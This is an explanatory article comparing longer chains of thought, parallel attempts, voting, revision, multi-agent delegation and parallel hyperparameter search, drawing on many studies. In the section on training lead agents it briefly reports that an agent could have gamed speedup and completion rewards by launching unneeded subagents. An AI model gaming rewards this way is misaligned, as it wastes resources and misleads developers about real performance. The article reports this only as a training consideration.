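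### How chain of thought escapes the limit

The theorem covers a single pass through the model. When a model writes a chain of thought (intermediate text before its answer), it makes a new pass for every token, so a model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform 80,000 layers of computation in sequence.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with T steps of chain of thought can solve any problem that circuits with T gates can. Their construction evaluates one gate per token. Each token's position determines which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, the feedforward block computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token.

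For example, a circuit might have inputs x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 and gates x₃ = NOT x₁ and x₄ = x₂ AND x₃. The model first writes 1 for x₃, then reads that 1 along with x₂ and writes 1 for x₄. If it wrote a dot instead of the value of x₃, it would have nothing new to read at the next step. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which models that wrote rows of dots before answering did no better than models that answered immediately.

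For models that store each number in a fixed number of bits, the advantage of chain of thought doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. Such a model can't even determine in one pass whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones, but it can with a chain of thought.

A very short chain, however, adds almost nothing to what a model can compute. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10. If each of 10 intermediate tokens is either 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and use the answer from the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. With 1,000 intermediate tokens, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible chains, which is too many to check this way.

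In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power transformers gain from longer chains of thought. The table combines their results with later ones.

| Extra computation for an input of length n | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Polynomially wider layers, or polynomially many blank tokens | Only problems in TC⁰ |
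| About log n steps of chain of thought | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n steps | All regular languages, among others |
| About n² steps | Connectivity in networks with one-way links, among others |
| Any polynomial number of steps | Exactly the problems in P |

A *regular language* is a problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. For example, such a machine can track which of five cups hides a ball as someone swaps them. The positive results in the table assume idealized attention and, in some cases, a slightly modified way of rescaling numbers between layers. They prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

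Chain of thought can also use more sequential steps than the problem requires, because the number of steps in Li and colleagues' construction depends on the circuit's size, not its depth. If a model wrote one token per cell, running Rule 110 on 1,000 cells for 1,000 rounds would take a million tokens, or about five and a half hours at 50 tokens per second. All the cells in a round can change at once, so the updates have a depth of only 1,000.

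### Repeating layers

A model can also gain depth by running some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. In the Rule 110 example, each repetition could update a whole row, so 1,000 repetitions would be enough. These would take 20 seconds if each repetition took 20 milliseconds, the time needed to produce a token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such *looped* transformers can carry out any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in as many iterations as the chain of thought has steps.

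Many problems need far fewer repetitions. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that about log n repetitions are enough to recognize every regular language. The method resembles the parallel scan for linear recurrences, because two consecutive swaps of cups can be combined into a single rearrangement.

Ordinary models without repeated layers can use the same method for inputs of limited length. If each layer can have its own parameters, an input of n tokens takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 32 layers can then handle 64 tokens and one with 80 layers about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

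The same paper shows that logarithmic depth is enough to determine whether two points in a network are connected. The model first records which points are joined by a direct link. In each round, it checks which pairs have a halfway point that both can reach, which doubles the length of the paths it can detect. After ten rounds, it has covered paths of up to 1,024 links.

The construction saves depth but needs n³ blank tokens, one for every combination of start, halfway point and end. By the paper's formula, 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 points, but the model would also need 2.1 million blank tokens. 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points, but the model would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens.

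According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), transformers with polynomially many blank tokens and a polylogarithmic number of repetitions can solve exactly the problems in NC. NC still excludes P-complete problems if the first claim of the Serial Scaling Hypothesis is true. The paper suggests using blank tokens and repetition as a faster alternative to chain of thought for moderately parallel problems.

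Mathematical reasoning may contain many such problems. Liu and colleagues consider it likely to be inherently serial because a grade-school word problem can be drawn as a graph of arithmetic steps, much like a circuit. A hard circuit can be written as a word problem, but if each intermediate result is used only once, the graph is a tree, and trees are often easier to parallelize. Evaluating a Boolean formula, which is a tree of AND, OR and NOT operations, takes only logarithmic depth. The resemblance to circuits therefore doesn't show how many sequential steps real word problems need.

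### Why diffusion may not add depth

A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it over many steps, each of which uses the output of the previous one. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process is less serial than a chain of thought: if each step uses a network in TC⁰, any problem that the model solves reliably is also in TC⁰, however many steps the model takes.

The proof starts from a theorem by Li and Yan (2024), which limits how far the model's output distribution can be from the correct one. The error is at most

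c × (d × (log T)³ / T + ε × √(log T))

where T is the number of steps, d is the number of dimensions in which the correct outputs vary, ε is the network's average error in estimating how to remove the noise, and c is a constant. The length of the input doesn't appear. If d stays fixed and ε is small enough, some fixed T gives the right answer more than half the time for inputs of every length. A fixed number of passes through a constant-depth network still has constant depth.

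The model is random, though, and a circuit has to be right every time. The solution is to run many copies with different random numbers and take a majority vote. If each copy is right with probability 75%, then for 100-bit inputs, about 555 copies make the chance of a wrong vote on any particular input smaller than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Because there are only 2¹⁰⁰ such inputs, at least one choice of random numbers must give the right answer for all of them. Building those numbers into the circuit removes the randomness. The proof doesn't give a way to find them, so it places the problem in a slightly looser version of TC⁰ that allows a separately designed circuit for each input length.

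The theorem doesn't apply if the dimension of the output grows with the problem, as it can when a model fills in a long text. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) relates the rounds of filling in blanks to the loops of a looped transformer, which add depth. The theorem also requires a network that removes noise accurately. A network trained for some other purpose could use the steps as a scratchpad and, according to Liu and colleagues, carry out any computation.

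They also point to experiments in which extra steps stopped helping. Image quality levelled off at about 300 steps, and a diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. The theorem would lead one to expect this, but the same would happen if those tasks needed little depth.

### Experiments with depth and chain of thought

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on one problem in TC⁰, adding numbers modulo 7, and on three that are probably outside it. One of the three was composing a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, the models mostly scored about 20% on this task, no better than guessing among five answers. With a chain of thought, they solved it well.

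A chain of thought also gives a model more information during training, because it contains the intermediate results. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers trained other models to predict the intermediate results without feeding them back in as input. These models did better than those trained only on final answers. But on the three harder problems they did much worse than models with a chain of thought, especially when they had few layers, so the extra steps helped beyond the information they added in training.

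But chain of thought also helped with long sums modulo 7, even though that problem is highly parallel. A gain from longer reasoning therefore doesn't prove that a problem is inherently serial. The problem may just be easier to learn one step at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal compared depth and width on a similar task with rearrangements of five objects. They trained one set of models with 6 to 24 layers and another set with six layers and different widths, then measured the longest sequence each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. They used the best of several runs for each size. The figures below come from the curves they fitted to the results.

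| Layers | Width | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 24 | 512 | about 310 |

Doubling the width added about seven rearrangements to the sequence a model could handle, while adding five layers roughly doubled its length. If the width trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of about 700 trillion to match the 24-layer one. That is an extreme extrapolation from widths of at most 1,024, but the two trends clearly differ. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) found a similar benefit from depth on a task that requires following a chain of references through a text. In models with two to six layers, each extra layer roughly doubled the number of references the model could follow.

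These are artificial tasks, chosen because the theory predicts that depth will help. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid robot, in which networks with eight layers of width 256 did better than networks with four layers of width 4,096, which had over 100 times as many parameters in their hidden layers. This is evidence that depth can matter more than size in a less artificial task, but the deeper networks may have learned better for reasons unrelated to the depth the task requires.

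### No matching theorem for training

These theorems all concern what a trained model can compute. Liu and colleagues report that they could neither find nor prove a similar result about training. They expect that someone eventually will, but for now their remarks on training are informal analogies. The theory therefore doesn't show that training needs a long series of gradient steps, and the lower bounds from convex optimization cover only the hardest functions in a class. Even a model that needs a long chain of thought to solve a problem might be trainable in far fewer sequential steps than developers use today.

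## Many attempts, many agents or one longer chain of reasoning

A longer chain of thought gives a model more steps in sequence, but the user has to wait for every extra token. A developer with spare chips can instead run the same amount of computation in parallel. The model can make several independent attempts, with a vote or a checker used to choose between them. The developer can also divide the task among several *agents*, which are models that work in a loop and use tools.

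These methods can involve the same amount of work but very different numbers of sequential steps. Sixty independent answers generated in parallel take about as long as one, while sixty answers that each revise the previous one take sixty times as long. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), studies that treat such methods as interchangeable uses of one "budget" are hard to compare, because the methods need different kinds of computation and fail in different ways.

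### Repeated attempts with a perfect checker

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, then

success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate of one attempt | Attempts for 50% | Attempts for 90% | Attempts for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
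| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

For small p, a 90% success rate takes about 2.3/p attempts. With enough chips, all 2,302 attempts in the last row can run at once, so the user waits about as long as for one attempt but pays for 2,302. If p is zero, no number of attempts helps.

Putting a benchmark's average success rate into this formula gives too high a result, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving half the problems on each attempt and never solves the other half. The average is 10%, so the formula predicts that 22 attempts per problem will solve 90% of the problems. In fact, they would solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or just under 50% of the total.

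The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and produced different attempts by randomly switching off parts of the network. One model with 4 billion parameters solved 20.3% of a set of maths problems in a single attempt with nothing switched off. With 16 attempts, it found a correct answer to only 22.0%. If each attempt had had an independent 20.3% chance of solving each problem, the figure would have been 97%. Either the attempts were nearly identical or most of the remaining problems were beyond the model. Another model, with a billion parameters, improved much more on grade-school word problems, from 44.5% to 64.9%.

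Repeated sampling drew wide attention in 2024. In a large-scale study, *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues found, according to *BatchParScale* (2026), that *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, can keep rising over many samples. Coverage is most useful where a program can check the answers. But once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more computation, as Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*.

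In the same year, Snell and colleagues compared small and large models on mathematics using equal amounts of computation. A small model with extra attempts or revisions could match a larger one, but only on questions the small model already solved some of the time, according to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

That trade affects which models are worth training. One pass of a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as 70 passes of a one-billion-parameter model. Roberts and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters and found that, for a fixed amount of inference compute, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Erdil's square-root rule implies that a model 70 times smaller would also write each token about eight times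 faster. But Roberts and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, which assumes a perfect checker, and they tested their scaling laws only on fairly simple tasks.

### Votes and imperfect checkers

Most questions have no perfect checker, so a common substitute is to take the answer that appears most often. This works if the correct answer is the most common one, even if it appears in a minority of attempts. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and its other attempts are scattered over dozens of wrong answers, the most common answer across enough attempts will almost always be right.

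Suppose that 30% of a model's attempts are right and 40% make the same mistake. Adding attempts to a vote makes the most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. A vote among 100 attempts is therefore right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right. With a perfect checker, ten attempts would produce a right answer 97% of the time.

A checker that makes occasional mistakes can also fail badly on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Out of 2,300 attempts, the checker will accept about two correct answers and 23 wrong ones, and more attempts won't improve that ratio.

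Yang and colleagues measured how much a developer can lose when choosing between answers. They had five inexpensive reasoning models each write three programs for each of 100 programming problems, then applied different selection rules to the same programs. Each problem came with a few public example inputs and outputs for testing, but hidden tests determined the final grade.

| How to choose one of three programs | Correct submissions out of 500 |
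|---|---|
| The model that wrote them picks one | 376 |
| The same, but take the first program if the model fails to pick | 437 |
| Run the example tests and take the program that passes the most | 453 |
| Perfect choice | 457 |
| *For comparison: a single attempt* | 419 |

When the model chose among three attempts, the results were worse than with a single attempt, mostly because it sometimes wrote a working program but then returned no usable choice. Using the example tests to choose found a working program in nearly every case where there was one, and cost 12 to 49% less than asking the model.

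In mathematics, which has nothing comparable to a test, the rule for choosing an answer mattered less. The models picked a correct answer in 186 of 292 cases and a three-way vote in 182, a difference that could be due to chance. Letting the model choose raised the average score by four percentage points over a single attempt.

That gain wasn't necessarily worth the money. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the five models, solved 46 of 60 maths problems in one attempt and 52 with three attempts and a judging stage, at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, solved 57 in one attempt at $0.103 per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak rates, the three attempts and judging cost half as much, slightly less than Opus, but were still less accurate.

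### Tasks that a vote can't shorten

Voting helps least when an attempt is too short to contain the solution. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. The models then had to add up the numbers for a list of words. When they had to answer immediately, none of the models, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters, could handle more than six words with 80% accuracy. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

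The researchers then tested whether parallel attempts could match a chain of thought. They had Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, give enough immediate answers to use as many tokens as a chain of thought, then took the majority answer. This was only marginally better than one immediate answer and far worse than the chain of thought. If a model can't work out a sum in one go, its answers are guesses, and there is no particular reason for the correct sum to be the most common guess.

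This was a preliminary test with one model, and it doesn't show that the task is inherently serial. Very shallow circuits can add a list of numbers. The researchers also tried products of small matrices, which probably need more depth as the list grows, and the models couldn't multiply even two without a chain of thought. But multiplying two small matrices takes only a fixed, small amount of computation. These models hadn't learned to do it in one pass, but other models might.

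A mistake anywhere in a long chain can ruin the result. If each step is right with probability q and the model never corrects itself, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ. The success rate falls to 50% after 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps with 99.9%.

Parallel attempts at each step could make the chain more reliable. If their errors were independent, a vote among three attempts would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.03% and extend the chain to about 2,300 steps. But voting on every step of the addition task improved Gemma 3 12B's results very little, probably because its attempts shared the same mistakes. Models without a chain of thought also made more errors once their earlier errors were in the text, while models trained to reason at length did not.

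Checking each step is much more powerful than voting on it. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, so a 90% chance of at least one success takes 2,357 attempts, or about 23,600 steps if every attempt runs to the end. If a checker can test each step, the model can make eight attempts at a step before continuing from a correct one. That takes 80 steps in total and succeeds 96% of the time. The solution is ten steps long in both cases, so the parallel attempts raise the chance of success without shortening the chain.

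### Revising an answer or starting again

The more disputed comparison is between a longer chain and several attempts that are each long enough to reach an answer.

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) argued for the longer chain. They tested five open models on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions. In the parallel version, a model made 3, 6 or 9 independent attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each, and a vote among them decided the answer. In the sequential version, it made the same number of attempts, but each attempt after the first tried to improve on the earlier work. Sequential refinement did better in 43 of the 45 combinations of model, test and number of attempts (95.6%), tied in one and lost narrowly in the other.

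Sequential attempts had their largest win with Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, which solved 76.7% of the 2025 AIME problems with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six parallel ones. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so that is 23 solved against 9, a gap far too wide to be chance. Many of the other wins are by one or two problems. The paper's figures are inconsistent in places. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the main results give 66.7% for six sequential attempts on the 2024 problems, but a comparison of seven ways to combine those attempts gives at most 56.7%, which would make the result a tie.

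Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *ParaThinker*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to write several separate lines of reasoning, or *paths*, at once and then combine them into a single answer. On four maths benchmarks, raising the limit on a single chain from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens increased the original 7-billion-parameter model's average score only from 67.4% to 68.9%. Eight paths of up to 16,000 tokens each reached 77.0%. Little of this gain came from the special training, since a simple vote among eight ordinary attempts reached 76.4%. The smaller model scored 49.8% with the longest chain, 60.4% with the vote and 63.2% with the trained paths.

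Wen and colleagues blame what they call *tunnel vision*. They had the smaller model continue from the beginnings of failed attempts. The longer the flawed beginning, the less often the model recovered, even with plenty of tokens left, whereas a new attempt doesn't have to build on those early mistakes.

How to divide a budget depends on its size, as their results for the smaller model on the 2024 AIME show:

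| Limit on total tokens | 1 path | 2 paths | 4 paths | 8 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 23.5% | 27.1% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| 16,000 | 26.1% | 29.2% | 30.2% | 22.3% |
| 32,000 | 28.3% | 34.8% | 38.1% | 35.0% |
| 64,000 | 27.1% | 35.8% | 43.3% | 41.5% |
| 128,000 | 27.4% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 48.1% |

Eight paths of 1,000 tokens each are nearly useless because few of them can reach an answer. Once each path has about 4,000 tokens, several paths do better than one, and larger budgets can support more paths.

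Sharma and Chopra's limit of 4,096 tokens can explain at most part of their result. It may have cut off attempts before they were finished, and larger models may need more room. But in the table above, paths of about that length still beat a single chain.

A more likely explanation is that the two studies extended the chain differently. Sharma and Chopra prompted the model to return to its work repeatedly, so it kept using its budget. Wen and colleagues only raised the maximum length. A model that stops after 20,000 tokens gains nothing from a limit of 128,000, while eight parallel paths do use more tokens. The flat scores Wen and colleagues found for a single chain therefore don't prove that more sequential reasoning would not have helped.

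#### Getting stuck

Rance and colleagues tested much longer chains, with up to 60 answers per problem, using three models on maths problems and games. Two of their methods produce one answer per round, each based on the previous one. The third, *recursive self-aggregation*, produces 12 answers at once, then 12 new ones that each draw on several from the round before. Five rounds give 60 answers in a twelfth of the sequential steps the other two methods need.

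On average, 54% of the runs got stuck within the first four rounds in an *attractor*, a group of similar answers that the process rarely leaves. This is harmless if the answers are correct, but at least 7.7% of the attractors contained only wrong answers to problems that the same model and method could get right in another run. With GPT-OSS-120B alone, revising did not consistently find correct answers to more problems than sixty fresh attempts did.

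Switching at random between three models made runs 21 percentage points less likely to get stuck. These runs also found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than fresh attempts with the same mixture of models. So a chain can reach solutions that are very unlikely in a single attempt, as long as something keeps it from getting stuck.

But these figures count a problem as solved if any of the sixty answers was correct. The mixture abandoned correct answers more often, and its final answers were worse than those of the strongest model working alone. A schedule that balanced mixing models with using the strongest one improved final accuracy by a little over two percentage points on two of the three problem sets. The tests included no frontier models.

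#### When revision helps

Yang and colleagues found almost no benefit from revision. They let two models criticize and rewrite their own answers, which changed the average score by +0.8 percentage points in mathematics and −0.5 in programming. Simple accounting helps to explain why. If a model's first answer is right with probability p, revision fixes a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share d of the right ones, then the score changes by

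(1 − p) × r − p × d

Suppose revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. Revision then raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 67%. A model that starts at 30% gains 11 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 7.

In many of Sharma and Chopra's tests the parallel score was 30 to 60%, which suggests there was a lot to fix. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash started at 99% in programming and 77% in mathematics. It could also use up to 131,072 tokens for its first answer, enough to find many of its mistakes before a separate round of revision began. A model that reasons at length already does some revising, so adding a round to its answer doesn't test the same thing as adding one to a short answer.

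#### Equal tokens, unequal time

All these comparisons use the same number of tokens or answers for both methods but leave out waiting time. At 50 tokens per second, six attempts of 4,096 tokens each take 82 seconds in parallel and more than eight minutes in sequence. A single chain of 128,000 tokens takes 43 minutes, while eight parallel paths of 16,000 tokens each take a little over five minutes.

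The parallel paths barely slow each other down on an otherwise idle chip, because each fetch of the parameters serves all of them, as it does for a batch of users. Wen and colleagues found that 16 paths took less than twice as long as a single path of the same length. On a chip that is already busy with other users, tokens in the extra paths take up as much capacity as any others. A user in a hurry might choose parallel attempts even when a longer chain would be more accurate.

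### Dividing one task among agents

Each independent attempt tries to do the whole task. A team of agents can instead divide the task, which can shorten the chain of steps that any one agent has to carry out. Usually a lead agent plans the work, sends parts of it to *subagents* and combines their reports.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a way to measure the saving, using teams that search for information and write research reports. Each use of a tool counts as one step, and so does each time the lead agent calls its subagents. The total work is the sum of everyone's steps. The critical path is shorter, because subagents working at the same time count only as much as the slowest of them:

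critical steps = lead agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent in each round

Dividing the total by the critical steps gives the speedup. Here are three ways to organize a job in which the lead agent takes 10 steps and calls its subagents once:

| Subagents' steps | Total steps | Critical steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 and 60 | 130 | 70 | 1.9 |
| 30, 30, 30 and 30 | 130 | 40 | 3.3 |
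| Eight times 30, with half of them duplicating the rest | 250 | 40 | 6.3 |

In the first case, three subagents finish early and wait for the fourth. Adding a fifth wouldn't help unless it took over some of the fourth's work. The last case has the highest speedup, but the user gets the result no sooner than in the second case and pays for nearly twice as many steps. A high speedup can therefore be a sign of waste, which is why *From Delegation to Coordination* reports it together with the quality of the answers, the critical steps and the total tokens. Counting steps also ignores how long each one takes, which may be a second for a web search and an hour for a test suite.

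Developers can train a lead agent to delegate, but they have to be careful what they reward. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to do this. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the lead agent earned rewards for a good result, for a real speedup over working serially, and for getting all its subagents to finish. The company gradually reduced the last two rewards to zero during training because the agent could otherwise have collected them by starting subagents it didn't need. The company has not released enough detail for outsiders to repeat the training or tell how much each reward contributed.

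#### The cost of coordination

Dividing a task among agents adds work that a single agent doesn't have. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares several forms of teamwork by the number of model calls they need. If one agent makes k calls, n independent agents make n × k, plus a final call to combine their answers. If the agents debate in d rounds, they make d × n × k calls and exchange about d × n messages. Four agents that take ten steps in each of three rounds make 120 calls, while a single agent would make ten.

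Coordination can also lengthen the critical path. Suppose a task has 100 steps that divide evenly among n subagents, and the lead agent needs one step to read each report. The time is then

100/n + n

Ten subagents finish in 20 steps, five times faster than a single agent. But 25 subagents take 29 steps and 50 take 52, because the lead agent spends most of its time reading their reports. The number of GPUs per reply has a similar optimum. Subagents could merge their reports in pairs, as processors do when adding a list of numbers in parallel, so that reading time would grow only with the logarithm of the number of subagents. However, each merge could lose a detail that turns out to matter.

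Experiments on teams of different sizes in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) fit this general picture. How efficiently a team used its tokens did not change in simple proportion to the number of agents, and a fixed structure for communication helped to control the overhead. (The title refers to Fred Brooks's book about software projects, known for the observation that adding people to a late project makes it later.)

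Dividing a task among subagents works best when the parts are independent and similar in size, and when each subagent can report its result briefly. Collecting the same ten facts about each of 50 companies is close to ideal. Finding a bug in a program is harder to divide, because the result of one test usually determines which test to run next, and an agent that joins halfway has to learn everything the others have ruled out.

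#### Actions that can't be undone

Agents often change the environment they work in, so a failed attempt can do harm. An agent that has sent the wrong email can't undo that by trying again. Yang and colleagues therefore let their models draft several plans for tasks in simulated apps, but carry out only the one they chose.

Comparing plans lowered the share of completed tasks by 4 to 5 percentage points on average, but the average is a poor measure of the method's value because two models often failed to carry it out. MiniMax M2.5 failed at some stage of the procedure in 159 of 160 tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B in 117, often because they produced no usable plan or choice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 82 tasks with two plans and 78 with none, a difference that could be due to chance. With a longer chain of reasoning, in which it stopped after every two steps to review its work, it completed only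 55.

If the agent works on something a computer can copy, such as a set of program files, this problem goes away. Each attempt can run on its own copy, and the developer keeps the best result.

### How many attempts equal a longer chain

With a reliable checker, it is possible to calculate how many short attempts would match one long chain. If a short attempt succeeds with probability p and the long chain with probability P, the number is

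k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

Suppose the long chain is eight times as long and succeeds half the time. If a short attempt succeeds 10% of the time, seven of them are as good as the chain. They use slightly fewer tokens and finish in an eighth of the time. If a short attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, matching the chain takes 693 attempts, which finish just as quickly but use 87 times as many tokens as the chain. If the solution doesn't fit into a short attempt at all, no number of attempts is enough.

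The most important feature of a task is therefore whether a short attempt can contain a complete solution. In many mathematics and programming competition problems it can, because a solution may take only a few thousand tokens once the model has the right idea. Most of a longer chain goes into searching for that idea, and parallel attempts can do this search instead. They can't replace the chain when the solution itself is long, as in Sinha and colleagues' addition task or a calculation in which every line uses the one above.

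The formula is a poor fit for tasks where answers are hard to check or attempts tend to fail together. Without a checker, the seven attempts at 10% succeed only if the correct answer is the model's most common one, and for hard questions it often isn't. If the model keeps making the same mistake, seven attempts may be worth little more than one. Software with good tests fits the formula best, because a program can check each attempt and discard the failures. An open research question fits it much less well, since judging an answer may take as long as producing it, and a misreading of the question will probably recur in every attempt.

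## Running experiments side by side

AI research depends on experiments, which a developer with many chips can run at the same time or one after another. To find the best learning rate for a new model, the developer could train a hundred copies at once with different rates and keep the best. Or it could train one copy, look at the result, pick a more promising rate and train again. That might take only ten runs, because each result guides the next choice, but each run can start only after the previous one finishes.

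An *adaptive round* is a set of experiments that a researcher chooses before seeing any of their results. The hundred simultaneous runs are one round, and the ten successive runs are ten rounds. If every experiment takes equally long and there are enough chips to run each round's experiments at once, the total search time is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of one experiment.

### How many rounds a search takes

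*Hyperparameters* are settings that developers choose and training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Grid search tries every combination of listed values, and random search draws combinations at random. Neither uses results from earlier runs, so all the runs can happen in one round. *Bayesian optimization* fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next combination, so in its basic form each run is a separate round.

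*Successive halving* saves compute by giving up early on settings that do badly. It trains many settings briefly, keeps the best ones, trains those for longer, and repeats. Despite the name, it often keeps a third instead of half. Suppose a full training run takes 81 hours on one machine, and the search starts with 81 settings:

| Round | Settings | Hours of training each has had by the end | New machine-hours |
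|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 54 |

The search uses 297 machine-hours, while training all 81 settings in full would use 6,561. If each run resumes from where it stopped, the five rounds take 1 + 2 + 6 + 18 + 54 = 81 hours, the same as one full run. So extra rounds don't have to add time if the feedback comes from unfinished runs.

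The search may discard a setting that starts slowly but would have ended up best. Starting with fewer settings and training each for longer reduces this risk, but nobody knows in advance how far to go. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, therefore run several versions of the search. In this example, one version starts 81 settings with an hour each, another starts 34 with three hours each, and so on until the last starts five with full runs. They reported that Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian methods.

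Successive halving makes poor use of parallel hardware. The search in the table would keep 81 machines busy only 4.5% of the time, because most would be idle after the first round. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that every run in a round also has to finish before any setting can advance, which causes further delay.

*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) removed both problems with an asynchronous version called ASHA. It advances a setting as soon as it ranks in the top third of the results so far, and gives any free machine a new setting to try. Some settings advance by mistake, but Li and colleagues estimate that this happens to only about √n of the first n settings, or 100 out of 10,000.

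They tested ASHA on two image-recognition tasks. With 25 machines, the time to find a good setting fell from nearly 400 minutes to about 40 on one task, and from about 700 to under 25 on the other. The first task gained less because a few hundred settings were enough to find a good one, so there was less work to share. In a test with 500 machines on language models, ASHA found good settings in about the time of one average full run, three times faster than Google's Vizier service. (Vizier ran without its early-stopping rule, which had a bug at the time.)

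*Population-based training* uses feedback to adjust hyperparameters during the training runs. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes training many models at once with different hyperparameters. From time to time, a model that is doing badly copies the parameters and hyperparameters of a better one, changes the hyperparameters slightly and continues. If this happens every 1,000 steps, a run of 100,000 steps contains about 100 rounds of feedback but takes no longer than an ordinary run.

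This method can also find settings that should change during training. Jaderberg and colleagues give a toy example in which the score is 1.2 − x² − y², and x and y both start at 0.9. There are two runs, one with hyperparameters that let it improve only x and one with hyperparameters that let it improve only y, so separately each gets stuck at about 0.4. A run that switches hyperparameters partway can improve x and then y, and approach the maximum of 1.2. But the method favours settings that help soon. In its basic form it also can't compare different architectures, because a model can't copy parameters from one with a different shape.

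Bayesian optimization can run in batches too, with the model proposing several settings at a time. The table compares the methods for 81 settings and at least 81 machines:

| Method | Rounds | Time (full runs) | Compute (full runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid or random search | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| Successive halving | 5 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Population-based training | one per exchange | 1 | 81 |
| Bayesian optimization, nine at a time | 9 | 9 | 81 |
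| Bayesian optimization, one at a time | 81 | 81 | 81 |

A search that uses feedback well should need fewer than 81 trials, so the last two rows are pessimistic.

### Batched bandits

Statisticians know precisely how many rounds are necessary for the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with noisy payoffs. The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the total payoff lost by not choosing the best option every time.

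*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) is motivated by clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups and use each group's results to plan the next. With two treatments, the paper's policy gives each to half of the first group. If one is clearly better, all later patients get it. Otherwise, the next group is split in the same way. If neither treatment is clearly better by the time the last group is treated, that group gets the one with the better average result so far.

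With M rounds and T patients, the worst-case regret grows roughly as T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). For a million patients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Rounds | Regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 (one patient at a time) | 1,000 |

For a million patients, five rounds are nearly as good as a million rounds of one patient each. The number of rounds needed grows with log log T, where T is the number of patients, so going from a million patients to a trillion adds only about one round.

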